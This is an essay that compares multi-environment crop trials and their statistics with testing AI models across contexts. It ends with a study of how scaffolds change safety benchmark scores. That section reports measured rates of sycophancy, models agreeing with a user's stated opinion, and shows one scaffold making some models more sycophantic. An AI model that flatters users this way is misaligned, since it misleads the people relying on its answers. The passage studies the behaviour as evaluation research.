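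The method is also partly circular, because each variety's results count toward the mean used to grade the environment. This hardly matters with 277 varieties but matters a lot with three models. Tool use has the lowest mean in the table, mainly because A does badly at it. Without A, the mean for tool use is 75, the same as for long documents, and non-English support becomes the hardest context. So part of A's steep slope comes from comparing A's scores with means that include them.

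Regression on the mean still has one practical advantage. Smith, Cullis and Thompson (2005) point out in *The analysis of crop cultivar breeding and evaluation trials* that farmers know roughly what their land yields, so they can look up their position on the line. A firm adopting AI usually doesn't have an equivalent figure, and would have to run several models on its own work to get one.

### Biplots

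AMMI, short for additive main effects and multiplicative interaction, gives every variety and every environment a score, without grading the environments in advance. It chooses the scores so that a variety's score times an environment's score comes as close as possible to the residual for that pair. It then repeats the procedure on what remains to get a second set of scores, and so on. Each set is an axis, and analysts usually keep one or two.

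For the three models, the first axis gives these scores:

| | Score on the first axis |
|---|---|
| Model A | 3.24 |
| Model B | −0.73 |
| Model C | −2.51 |
| Short chat | −0.20 |
| Long documents | 1.74 |
| Tool use | −3.33 |
| Non-English support | 1.78 |

Multiplying A's score by the score for tool use gives −10.8, close to the residual of −11.7. A model does better in a context than the averages predict when their scores have the same sign, and worse when the signs are opposite. This axis accounts for 69 per cent of the interaction, and a second axis accounts for the rest, because a table with three models needs at most two axes. A biplot shows the scores for varieties and environments as points on one graph, with an axis in each direction.

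If an analyst kept only the first axis, the predictions for short chat would be close to the averages, 87.7 for A and 89.5 for B, because short chat scores almost zero on that axis. The analyst would then recommend B, although A leads by 8 points on short chat in this table.

The same smoothing can help when the data are noisier. A model of the whole table estimates the yield at each site using results from every site, which removes some of the chance variation that sometimes lets a poor variety win. FAO reports a test on independent data in which two varieties were recommended for each location. Choosing them by modelled yields, from either AMMI or regression, gave yields 4 to 5 per cent higher on average than choosing them by the results observed at that location.

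A GGE biplot differs in its first step, where the analyst subtracts only the environment means, so the axes combine a variety's general performance (G) with its interaction (GE). The analyst then joins the outermost varieties into a polygon and draws a line from the centre of the graph at right angles to each side. These lines divide the graph into sectors, and the variety at the corner of a sector is the apparent winner in all the environments in that sector. Supporters of the two methods have argued at length over which is better. Yan, Kang and colleagues (2007) wrote *GGE biplot vs. AMMI analysis of genotype-by-environment data* in reply to an AMMI proponent who had questioned whether GGE biplots were legitimate.

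Yang and colleagues object to how people use both kinds of graph. A flat graph leaves out everything beyond the second axis. In Alberta's spring wheat trials from 1981 to 2002, the first two axes covered as little as 45 per cent of the relevant variation in one year and 83 per cent in another, and readers can't tell from the graph which kind of year it shows. The number of groups also depends on the number of axes used. For the nine Ontario places, AMMI gives two groups with one axis and three to six with more.

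Biplots usually have no margins of error either. Biplots of the Ontario wheat data seemed to show variety 18 winning at two places and variety 8 at the other seven. Yang and colleagues resampled the data and found that the intervals for the two varieties' scores on the second axis overlapped, so they concluded that the graph did not support this claim. But their intervals may be too wide, because the direction of an axis is arbitrary and an interval grows if the axis flips between resamples. This may be why one variety with a score of 1.45 had an interval from −1.72 to 1.76.

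The yields themselves are clearer. Variety 18 yielded 1.1 tonnes per hectare more than variety 8 at one place and 1.0 less at another. The plot error that Yang and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.18 for such differences, so the ranking of these two varieties really did reverse between the two places that year. One year of trials cannot show whether it would reverse again. In Alberta, the pattern of winners did not repeat from year to year, and researchers there saw no reason to divide the province.

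Yang and colleagues want a statistical test before anyone uses a biplot to select or recommend a variety. FAO's evidence suggests that being too strict can lower yields. The analysis used four years of data, and two other years were used to check the results. Recommending every variety that did not differ significantly from the best at the 5 per cent level meant recommending five on average, and their yields were over 3 per cent lower than those of the top-ranked variety alone. The two positions are compatible, because a farmer has to sow something and may as well sow the variety with the best estimate, but an agency that wants to divide a region permanently should first show that the pattern repeats.

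### Factor-analytic mixed models

The usual forms of AMMI and GGE require a result for every variety in every environment. Trials seldom provide this, because breeders drop poor lines and add new ones each year. *Plant Variety Selection Using Interaction Classes* (Smith, Norman and colleagues, 2021) uses Australian wheat trials with 622 varieties in 73 environments. Of the 96 varieties in the final stage of testing in 2017, 27 had been in the trials in all four years and 30 were in them for the first time.

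A mixed model can handle these gaps. It treats some effects as random draws from a distribution, and it pulls a variety's estimate towards the average when there is little data on that variety. The factor-analytic version treats yields in two environments as two different traits that may be correlated. If the correlation is high, a variety that does well in one environment will probably do well in the other. Modelling 73 environments this way requires estimating 2,701 variances and covariances, too many for most data sets. The model therefore assumes that a few unobserved factors produce the correlations. Each environment has a loading on each factor, much like an AMMI score, and using two factors reduces the number of parameters to about 220.

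When all the environments have positive loadings on the first factor, that factor represents general performance together with interaction that changes the size of the differences between varieties but not their order. Later factors usually have positive loadings for some environments and negative ones for others, so they represent crossovers. Smith and colleagues group environments with the same signs on every factor into what they call interaction classes. There should be little crossover within a class, so a variety's average across that class is meaningful.

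Three AI models are too few to fit such a model properly, but the two GGE axes of the invented table can illustrate the sorting rule:

| Context | Loading on axis 1 | Loading on axis 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 0.8 | −5.8 | 1 |
| Long documents | 11.4 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Non-English support | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2 |
| Tool use | −7.3 | 10.7 | 3 |

No two models reverse order between contexts in class 2, although A and B tie in one of them. But the rule is sensitive to small changes in the results when a loading is near zero. The long-documents context has a loading of only 0.3 on the second axis, so such a change could move it into the same class as short chat.

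Factor-analytic models generally fit well, and most Australian breeding programmes use them. Their main weakness is that the factors have no meaning outside the data. Smith and colleagues note in their 2005 review that the loadings cannot be used to predict results for an individual farm, because a farm that was not in the trials has no loading. Regression on measured conditions such as rainfall or sowing date often explains only a small part of the interaction, but it can be applied wherever those measurements are available.

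### Which environments count

All these methods describe where each candidate does well, but the choice also depends on how common each environment is. Suppose 70 per cent of an operator's use is short chat and the other three contexts make up 10 per cent each. A's expected success rate is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.1 × (86 + 60 + 80), or 85.6 per cent, while C's is 82.0 and B's is 81.2. B has the highest plain average but comes last under these weights. The plain average gives short chat a weight of 25 per cent, and A overtakes B once that weight passes one third.

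An operator's mix of use corresponds to a breeder's target population of environments. *Integrating Envirotyping and Phenomics for AI-Enabled Multi-Environment Genomic Prediction in Crop Breeding* (2026) stresses that this population is a distribution. It covers the types of environment, how frequent they are and how farmers manage them, and a list of trial sites cannot replace it. FAO recommends allocating test sites in proportion to the importance of each area and farming practice, so that a plain average across sites already has roughly the right weights. AI testers could allocate tests across contexts in the same way, or they could test each context equally and weight the results afterwards. The second approach lets operators with different mixes of use share one set of results. An operator may also want to give extra weight to contexts in which failure is more harmful.

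When a target population is very mixed, agronomists may divide it into groups of similar environments, often called mega-environments. *Using large soybean historical data to study genotype by environment variation* (Krause, Dias and colleagues, 2022) cites several definitions, including areas with similar stresses and growing practices, environments with the same winning varieties, and environments with little crossover in rankings among them. A group need not form one continuous area on the map. Krause and colleagues found two or three groups in 31 years of North American soybean trials.

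The right grouping depends on its purpose. Short chat and long documents belong together for recommending a model, because A performs best in both. But all the residuals matter when deciding what kinds of models to develop, and they put long documents much closer to non-English support. FAO found a similar difference in trials of ten bread wheat varieties at 20 Italian locations. One variety was the best choice at 12 locations and three others were best at the rest, but grouping by overall similarity separated the south from the north and centre.

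### One variety for everywhere, or one for each place

Recommending different varieties for different areas can increase yields. FAO reports that an AMMI analysis divided ten lucerne-growing locations in northern Italy into three areas. In later trials, varieties chosen for a specific area outyielded the varieties with the best overall averages by 6 per cent in one area and 3 per cent in another.

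The case for broad adaptation is largely statistical. Atlin, Baker and colleagues (2000), in *Selection Response in Subdivided Target Regions*, treat performance in the whole region and in one part of it as correlated traits. Selecting across the whole region uses more trials, so the estimates are more precise, but they are estimates of a slightly different trait. In the standard form of this calculation, the gain in the subregion from selecting across the whole region, relative to selecting within the subregion, is

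r × √(H / h)

where r is the genetic correlation between the two traits, H is the heritability of the mean over all the region's trials, and h is the heritability of the mean over the subregion's trials alone. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 0.8 and h is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.85 the ratio is 1.08, so even farmers in the subregion do better with varieties chosen for the whole region. With a correlation of 0.7 it is 0.89, and local selection wins. The break-even correlation is 0.79. FAO's *Indications based on predicted yield gains* likewise notes that wide adaptation need not have the lower predicted gain, because it draws on more environments.

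Only the part of the interaction that repeats from year to year can justify dividing a region. In the Italian bread wheat trials, four subregions accounted for 32 per cent of the interaction between varieties and locations, and the interaction left within them was not significant. Two AMMI axes accounted for 38 per cent but needed nearly twice as many parameters. The subregions did almost as well as the more complex model, partly because the analysts had used the trials to define them.

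A broadly adapted variety may also give up very little yield. In another FAO example with nine varieties, low-, medium- and high-yielding sites each had a different top variety. Messapia, the top variety on medium-yielding sites, was almost never significantly worse than any other variety at any yield level.

An AI operator can switch between models far more easily than a farmer can switch between varieties, which strengthens the case for local choice. Sending tool use to B and everything else to A would raise the expected success rate from 85.6 to 87.4 per cent in the operation that is mostly short chat, and from 80 per cent for B alone to 83.5 per cent with equal weights. But the operator would have to maintain two models and recognise the context of each request, and sorting errors would quickly reduce the 1.8-point gain in the mostly short chat operation.

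### Four kinds of prediction

Both broad and local choices require people to predict results. How hard this is depends on whether the trials included the variety and the environment. The AI equivalents in this table are inferences.

| | Environment in the trials | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Known variety | Crop: a variety at a site where so far only others have grown. AI: a tested model in a context where testers have run only other models | Crop: an established variety in a new district. AI: an established model in a clinic that has never used one |
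| New variety | Crop: a new line at long-standing trial sites. AI: a new version at a firm with records of earlier versions | Crop: a new line in a new district. AI: a new version in a use that nobody has tested |

Predicting how a known variety will perform in a known environment means filling a gap in the table. Breeders increasingly plan for such gaps, growing each variety in only some of the environments to save money. The soybean data of Krause and colleagues contain 0.47 per cent of the possible combinations of lines, places and years. This is the easiest kind of prediction, but it can still be wrong if the interaction is strong. In the invented table, B scores an average of 2.3 points above the average of A and C in the three contexts other than non-English support, where A and C average 71. If nobody had run B on non-English support, the obvious estimate would therefore be 73.3, but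 its true score there is 80.

Breeders predict how a new variety will perform by using its DNA to relate it to varieties they have already tested. An AI developer could use results from earlier versions in a similar way, but has no equivalent of a pedigree to show how much of their behaviour a new version will share. Predicting performance in a new environment requires either measurements that describe it or good grounds for placing it in an existing group. For AI, useful measurements might include the languages people use, the length of their documents and the tools available to the model, but nobody has yet shown which of these matter the way rainfall does for wheat. Predicting how a new variety will perform in a new environment requires both kinds of information, without direct results for the variety or the environment.

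Sandro, Bhatta and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic prediction for targeted populations of environments in oat (Avena sativa)*, tested several of these tasks separately on 25 years of oat trials in the American Midwest. They hid part of the data, predicted it from the rest and calculated the correlation between predicted and observed yields. The correlation was 0.57 for varieties with no trial results. For places left out of the data, it averaged 0.28 in one group of sites and 0.55 in each of two others. Each year is a new environment even on the same farm, and for years left out the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.29 across each group of sites, though about 0.5 at the largest individual sites.

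A test of a prediction method has to leave out the same kind of thing the user wants to predict. The 2026 review warns that a method can do well when analysts hide results at random and still fail when the environment changes, because the remaining data usually include other results from the same place and year. Keeping some benchmark questions secret has the same limitation for AI, because the secret questions come from the same context as the public ones. To find out how a model will do in hospitals outside the trial, a developer would have to leave whole hospitals out of the data and predict their results, as Sandro and colleagues did with places.

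## What crop trials have shown about predicting performance elsewhere

Crop researchers can check a forecast by waiting for the next harvest. Several have compared early trial results with later ones from other years or from farms, and their findings differ a good deal. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the crop or trait studied, and some from how researchers designed the trials or averaged the results.

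### From a promising gene to a better crop

Over the past two decades, journals have published many reports that changing one or a few genes raised the yield of crops such as rice, maize and soya bean by 10 to 68 per cent. In *Scale up trials to validate modified crops’ benefits*, Khaipho-Burch, Cooper and colleagues (2023) compare these figures with the gains that breeders regard as breakthroughs, which are 1 to 5 per cent in a single generation, measured over several years and many locations. Most of the larger gains came from greenhouses or small field trials. The two ranges cover different genes, so they do not show how much any particular gain would shrink in larger trials, but hardly any of the published gains have led to higher yields on farms.

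The seed company Corteva tested 1,671 genes from 47 species in maize, between 2010 and 2018 according to Seed World (2021). Khaipho-Burch and colleagues report that 22 of the genes raised yield enough in a first trial to justify more work, but only one, zmm28, went on to give the kind of gain the company wanted. *Successes and insights of an industry biotech program* (Simmons, Lafitte and colleagues, 2021) presents the same programme as a success, with a validation rate of over 1 per cent. That rate fits 22 genes rather than one, so the two accounts seem to count success at different stages.

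Chance alone can produce a pattern like this. If a useless gene had one chance in a hundred of passing the first trial (an invented figure), about 17 out of 1,671 useless genes would pass. Luck also inflates the winners' leads. Heritability for a single plot of German cereals is 0.18, so a variety that yields 10 per cent above average in one plot should keep, on average, a lead of about 1.8 per cent. If the 10 per cent lead came from three years of trials at 12 sites with two replicates, the variety should keep a lead of about 8 per cent. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

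*Overexpression of zmm28 increases maize grain yield in the field* (Wu, Lawit and colleagues, 2019) describes how Corteva tested its one clear success. Maize already has the gene, and the researchers made it more active and switched it on earlier in the plant's life. They produced 52 modified versions of a maize line, and 46 yielded more than unmodified controls. They retested the best six at several locations, where the gains were 186 to 302 kilograms per hectare, and kept two in which the inserted DNA was complete. They bred these two into elite parent lines and compared 48 hybrids with their controls at 58 locations from 2014 to 2017. The two versions beat the controls 79 and 78 per cent of the time. The average gain, according to Khaipho-Burch and colleagues, was about 2 per cent.

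Other measurements rose much more than yield did. Photosynthesis rose 8 to 9 per cent in plants grown in pots, and nitrogen uptake rose 16 to 18 per cent in plants grown in nutrient solution. A researcher who had stopped testing there might have expected a far larger harvest.

Khaipho-Burch and colleagues want journals to apply five criteria to any claim that a few genes raise yield. The AI equivalents in the last column are inferences.

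| Criterion | Mistake it guards against | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the standard measure of yield | Treating longer grains as a larger harvest | Count finished work instead of answers that look good |
| Repeat the trial across plots, places and years | Reporting only the best plots | Test in several settings and periods, and report every run |
| Match the varieties, planting density and practices on farms | Measuring single plants that have room to spread | Use the operator's own instructions, tools and users |
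| Use appropriate controls | Beating an obsolete variety, or crediting the gene with an effect of other DNA inserted with it | Compare with the system now in service, and try the new scaffold with the old model |
| Start with genes that breeders may have missed | Rediscovering something that commercial varieties already have | Check that current systems do not already have the improvement |

Planting density matters because plants compete. A gene that makes a plant taller can raise its yield by letting it take light from its neighbours, but that advantage disappears in a field where every plant has the gene.

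Early results can be a much better guide when breeders use the whole genome. Science Societies' *The Big BIT maize experiment* (2025) describes a Corteva study of 7,662 hybrids at 23 locations over three years. The company's breeders predicted performance by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. Their predictions correlated strongly with field results, even for candidates with no field records of their own. Corteva was testing its own method, but the study suggests that early selection can work, and that the poor record of single genes comes from relying on one large effect in small trials.

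### One year and the next

Farmers often choose seed based on the previous year's trial results. *How Does the "Top" Corn Hybrid in a Trial Perform* (Lauer, 1995) used Wisconsin maize trials from 1977 to 1995 to test how well this works.

| Hybrid chosen | Chance of beating the trial average next year | Chance of reaching the top tenth next year |
|---|---|---|
| An average hybrid | 49% | 7% |
| The top hybrid at one location | 74% | 20% |
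| The top hybrid across a zone of three or four locations | 74% | 22% |
| A hybrid that was top in both | 81% | 24% |

Last year's winner was a good bet to be above average, but it missed the top tenth about four times in five.

More years of trial data may improve predictions only a little. Yan and Rajcan (2003), in *Prediction of Cultivar Performance Based on Single‐ versus Multiple‐Year Tests in Soybean*, analysed Ontario trials from 1991 to 2000. One year of trials at several locations was enough to identify varieties that would do well or badly the next year, and two to four years of data predicted only slightly better. Yan and Rajcan still recommend using two years of data, because the extra data allowed firm conclusions about more varieties. Their earlier paper, *Biplot Analysis of Test Sites and Trait Relations of Soybean in Ontario* (2002), found that variety rankings differed between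 sites in the same area every year from 1994 to 1999. Averages across sites could therefore predict the next year fairly well even though no single site's ranking held everywhere.

The Ontario result seems to conflict with the German cereal figures, in which the heritability of a one-year trial cannot exceed 0.71, but much of the conflict comes from using different measures. With 12 sites and two replicates, heritability for those cereals rises from 0.61 with one year of data to 0.75 with two and 0.81 with three. The expected correlation with the following year's results rises only from 0.61 to 0.67 and then 0.70, because the following year has its own weather and plot errors. Extra years of trials therefore improve estimates of lasting differences between varieties more than they improve forecasts of the next year's results.

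The amount of trial data needed also depends on the crop. *Using Crop Performance Data to Select Hybrids and Varieties* (Bowman, 1998) found that in North Carolina trials, one year of data from several locations was adequate for mid-season maize, but two years were better for early and full-season maize, barley, cotton, oats, soybean and wheat. Barley and cotton varieties changed rank from year to year, and adding sites cannot average out that variation. The probability of choosing high-yielding entries ranged from 0.54 for medium-maturing cotton to 0.94 for full-season maize.

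Waiting for more years of data means passing over new varieties. In Bowman's trials, 51 per cent of the early-season maize hybrids were new each year, compared with 27 per cent of the barley varieties, so a maize farmer who insisted on three or four years of data would ignore many of the newest and possibly best hybrids. The same rule would probably be worse for AI, where developers often replace a model within a year. Arief, Desmae and colleagues note in *Utilization of Multiyear Plant Breeding Data to Better Predict Genotype Performance* that even breeders who have several years of data often select using only one year's data.

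In British spring barley, using extra years of data made the forecasts worse. *Opportunities to Improve the Recommendation of Plant Varieties under the Recommended List* (2024) compares forecasts for 153 varieties with their rankings at 29 sites the following year. The median correlation was 0.518 for forecasts based on the previous year's averages across all sites, and 0.324 for those based on a site's own average over the previous five years. At one Scottish site, the forecasts did well in 2007, but every method failed in 2016.

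Part of the problem was that the official selection tool takes a simple mean of whatever results exist, although new varieties have been in fewer trials than old ones. Suppose an old variety yields 6 tonnes per hectare in four ordinary years and 8 in a good one, for an average of 6.4. A new variety tested only in the good year, with a yield of 7.5, would rank above it despite yielding less in the one year they were both tested. A mixed model that allowed for differences between years raised the correlation for five years of data from all sites to 0.571, the highest of the eight methods. The model also used the varieties' DNA, so the improvement may not be due to the fairer averaging alone.

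### The nearest trial

Iowa State University's extension service advises farmers not to trust the closest trial more than a regional average. Rouse (2010), in *Using Yield Trial Data to Make Variety Selections*, explains that one location's results reflect everything that happened there that season, including the weather, pests and diseases, while a farmer can know only the soil and the variety in advance. Picking the trial with the most similar soil, tillage, crop rotation or summer heat does not help much, because these factors combine with the rest in unpredictable ways. The farmer's field next year would need almost identical conditions to produce the same ranking, so a variety that does well on average across many locations is a safer choice.

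Rouse gives reasons but no figures, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In the British barley trials, a site's own five-year average was the worst forecast. But when the researchers analysed five years from one site with a mixed model, the correlation rose to 0.518, the same as for one year of simple averages from all sites. In Wisconsin, the top hybrid at one location beat the next year's average as often as the top hybrid in a whole zone. A local trial is therefore useful, particularly with several years of data and a proper analysis, but relying on one season is risky. The Wisconsin hybrids that led both locally and across the zone did best, probably in part because a hybrid that wins twice tends to have a larger real lead.

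Physical distance is also a poor guide to which trials are relevant. Wageningen University & Research's *European variety testing improves when countries link their data* explains that one country's trials can help compare varieties in another if the varieties show a similar pattern of performance in both. For AI, a hospital might learn more from a distant hospital where models rank in the same order than from a nearby one where they do not. Somebody would have to run the same models in the hospitals being compared to find out whether the rankings match.

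### Plots and farms

American trials of leaf fungicides from 1999 to 2019 suggest that an average effect measured on research plots can carry over well to working farms, even though the plots are small and tended with special machinery. Spraying raised maize yields by about 2 per cent both in 114 small-plot trials and in 300 trials on commercial farms. For soybean, the gains in 83 small-plot trials were also similar to those in 479 farm trials. The effect varied almost twice as much among small-plot trials as among farm trials, perhaps because the small plots covered a wider range of products and conditions, whereas most of the maize farms were in Iowa. But these trials compared sprayed crops with unsprayed ones, so they do not show whether a ranking of varieties would carry over.

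Klepatzki, Döring and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing the reliability of maize variety data from on-farm trials*, examined how consistently varieties ranked from year to year. They grew six maize varieties for three years on four farms and at two research stations in and around Berlin. For each site, they calculated the variance of each variety's yield rank over the years and added up the six variances, so a low total means a consistent ranking. The stations had totals of 4.3 and 8.0, while the farms ranged from 3.7 to 18.3. Random rankings would give an average total of 17.5, so the ranking on the least consistent farm was no steadier than chance. On that farm, the variety Ingrid ranked first, then last, then first again.

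A consistent site need not predict results at other sites. The yields that Klepatzki and colleagues report allow a rough check of whether the stations' averages matched those of the farms:

| Variety | Mean of two stations (tonnes of dry matter per hectare) | Mean of four farms |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Aabsolut | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Torres | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| Kalvin | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| LG30218 | 16.6 | 16.2 |
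| Mazurka | 16.5 | 16.3 |

The same three varieties ranked highest at the stations and on the farms. Torres was third at the stations and first on the farms, so a farmer who chose Aabsolut from the station results would have given up about 3 per cent. That gap may be due to chance, since neither Torres nor Aabsolut differed significantly from Ingrid over all six sites. Klepatzki and colleagues call their results preliminary, and six varieties are too few for a firm conclusion. The results also depended on the trait measured. The varieties' ranking by starch content was more consistent on most of the farms than at either station.

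The design of a plot can reverse the ranking of varieties. In *The tricot citizen science approach applied to on-farm variety evaluation*, Van Etten, Abidin and colleagues (2020) describe wheat plots only four rows wide, where height differences between neighbouring varieties caused a bias of 10 per cent and changed the ranking. They are less worried by another complaint about small plots, that the chosen varieties yield less when they move to larger ones, because regression to the mean would produce such a drop with plots of any size.

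Differences in how farmers manage their fields probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. American commercial farms have the equipment to treat a large field much as a researcher treats a plot. But management cannot be the whole explanation, because in the Kenyan trials described earlier, the gain for maize remained after adjusting for management and other differences, while the gain for soybean did not.

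### Three varieties per farmer

Researchers can also ask farmers to run the trial. In tricot, short for "triadic comparisons of technologies", each farmer receives three varieties from a longer list, grows them in the usual way on small plots and ranks them. Ranking takes little training, less than measuring yield would. According to van Etten and colleagues, a trial of about 12 varieties typically needs 100 to 200 farms, and more if the region contains several distinct environments. With 150 farms, each variety would grow on about 37 of them, and any two varieties would grow together on about seven.

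To combine the farmers' rankings, analysts use the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each variety a positive number called its worth. The probability that a farmer ranks A first among A, B and C is A's worth divided by the sum of all three. The probability that B then comes second is B's worth divided by the sum of B's and C's. If the worths of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. Analysts used to split each ranking into three pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry model, which handles only pairs. This made the results look more certain than they were, because the three pairs are not independent evidence. A farmer who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

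Chatbot Arena ranks AI models from similar evidence, visitors' choices between two answers. The comparison with tricot is an inference, but both methods combine many small judgements without anyone having to try every candidate. An important difference is that a farmer watches three varieties for a whole season, while a visitor may judge an answer within a minute and miss a mistake in it. Tricot's organisers also aim for a representative range of farms and record the conditions on each, so that they can look for interactions between varieties and conditions. Chatbot Arena's visitors select themselves and choose their own questions.

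In a closer AI equivalent, each of 150 firms would use three of 12 models, assigned at random, for several weeks of ordinary work, and its staff would rank them. The results could show whether different kinds of firm prefer different models, but not how much better the preferred model is, because ranks give only an order. For the same reason, Van Etten and colleagues want yield measurements when breeders need to know how much their varieties have improved.

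### Places and years outside the trials

Most farmers need yield forecasts for fields where no trial was run, in a year whose weather is still unknown. *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments* (Hrachov, Piepho and colleagues, 2025) tested such forecasts on rice trials in Bangladesh. The baseline model predicts the same differences between varieties in every new environment. The other models let each variety respond differently to measured weather and soil. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and observed yields of summer rice.

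| Model | One site-year left out | Entire site and entire year left out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.618 | 0.589 |
| Best model with weather and soil | 0.638 | 0.593 |
| Most flexible model, with 908 parameters | 0.601 | 0.577 |

In the realistic case, where both the site and the year were new, detailed information about the environment improved the correlation by only 0.004. Even this may overstate the improvement, because the best model condenses the weather and soil data into two combined measures that the researchers derived from all the trials, including the ones they then left out. The most flexible model fitted the existing data best but made the worst predictions.

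Hrachov and colleagues suggest that the measurements did not match the rice plants' growth stages closely enough, and that public weather data could not capture how irrigation affected field conditions. To predict a new year, the models also had to use average past weather instead of that year's actual weather. Better measurements might help, but nearly all the predictive power in these trials came from how the varieties performed in general.

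In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) used North American maize trials to test whether explanations of yield carry over to later years. Each explanation was a list of 16 weights, one for each environmental condition, such as heat at flowering or water in the soil. A weight gives the direction and strength of a condition's association with yield. They built one list from five years of trials and another from the following year, then measured how similar the two were. A score of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means no relation.

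| What the weights explain | Median similarity to the following year, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|
| Average yield in each environment | 0.83 |
| How yield differences between hybrids change | 0.30 |
| Average grain moisture in each environment | 0.91 |
| How moisture differences between hybrids change | 0.86 |

The explanations of average yield carried over well. In a final test on 2024, their similarity score was 0.81, within the range the researchers had set in advance. The explanations of why some hybrids gained on others mostly did not carry over, although their score varied from 0.01 in 2020 to 0.82 in 2019.

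Unstable estimates do not fully account for this failure. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi resampled the data behind a hybrid-specific explanation and rebuilt it, the new version closely resembled the old one, with similarity scores of 0.77 to 0.95. From 2020 to 2023, an explanation's similarity to the following year's was only 0.01 to 0.36. Chance differences in where each year's trials took place may still explain part of the mismatch, since the 2024 trials had only 22 usable environments for estimating 16 weights. But the explanations of average yield had the same limitation and still held up.

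The hybrid-specific score rose from 0.30 to 0.51 when the researchers split the environments at random, mixing earlier and later years. Random splits can therefore make explanations, as well as predictions, look better than they are.

The yield and grain moisture results come from the same maize trials and the same method, so the contrast between them must be due to the trait rather than the crop or the design. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi do not identify the mechanism. Testers of AI should probably expect similar differences between measures. A model's speed, for example, might carry over to a new firm when its error rate does not, so they would need to check each measure separately.

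## Controlled tests of the same AI model in different contexts

The AI equivalent of a multi-site crop trial is to run the same models on the same tasks in several contexts. AI researchers can give a model an identical question with and without a piece of surrounding software, whereas nobody can repeat a growing season with only the rainfall changed. Several groups published experiments of this kind in 2026. Treating their contexts as sites is a loose inference, because the contexts are artificial set-ups rather than clinics or firms.

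### Six models in four set-ups

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks to six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third benchmark tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth tests for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

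Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

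The full design had 62,808 runs, and 60,112 remained after Gringras excluded faulty records. Gringras excluded all of Gemini's sycophancy results because they came from an older version of the model.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the critic and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. The ReAct and critic scaffolds stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling set-ups equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the safety rate by 7.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

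The variation between individual answers divides up as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else, mainly differences between single questions and answers | 77.6% |

Scaffolds can still matter even though benchmarks account for about 33 times as much variation, because the benchmark share mostly reflects how hard each benchmark is. In direct use, models gave safe answers to 90.8 per cent of the BBQ questions and only 33.8 per cent of the sycophancy questions. Like the effect of rainfall at a site, this difference cancels out when a buyer compares models.

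The scaffold share is also small because each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary a great deal. About 74 per cent of answers are safe, so the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The variance between the averages of the four set-ups is only about 0.0009, roughly half a per cent of that. A scaffold can therefore make seven more answers in every hundred unsafe and still account for almost none of the variation.

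Averaging over models hides even more. This table shows the percentage of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
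| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change under map-reduce is 0.4 points, because Llama's gain cancels out Opus's loss. An operator who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy, which is about right for Mistral but badly wrong for Opus and Llama.

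The five models rank in the same order on sycophancy in direct use, with ReAct and with the critic, so for ranking them these three set-ups amounted to one trial site. Under map-reduce, Opus drops from first to third, a crossover interaction. GPT-5.2 leads Opus there by 13.6 points, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance with about 500 questions each. Opus's 6.5-point lead in direct use is less secure, since its 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 points.

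Unlike the other scaffolds, map-reduce changes the question. When it splits up a question from one of the three multiple-choice benchmarks, it tends to lose the answer options. Gringras traced 423 sub-questions and found option markers in only 8, although half of the original inputs contained some. In a test on 200 questions, putting the options back recovered 91 per cent of the lost safety for Opus, 40 to 66 per cent for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none for Llama.

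So much of the 7.3-point fall comes from a scaffold that damages exam questions, which ordinary users seldom ask. The size of the fall also depends on how the programmer built the scaffold. On 50 bias questions, scores fell 4 points with a commercial-style map-reduce chain that showed the original question at every step, and 28 points with Gringras's own version. The scaffolds were simple defaults without web search, and Opus built most of the test software. Excluding Opus reduces the average fall to 5.6 points.

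### The reliability of a single safety score

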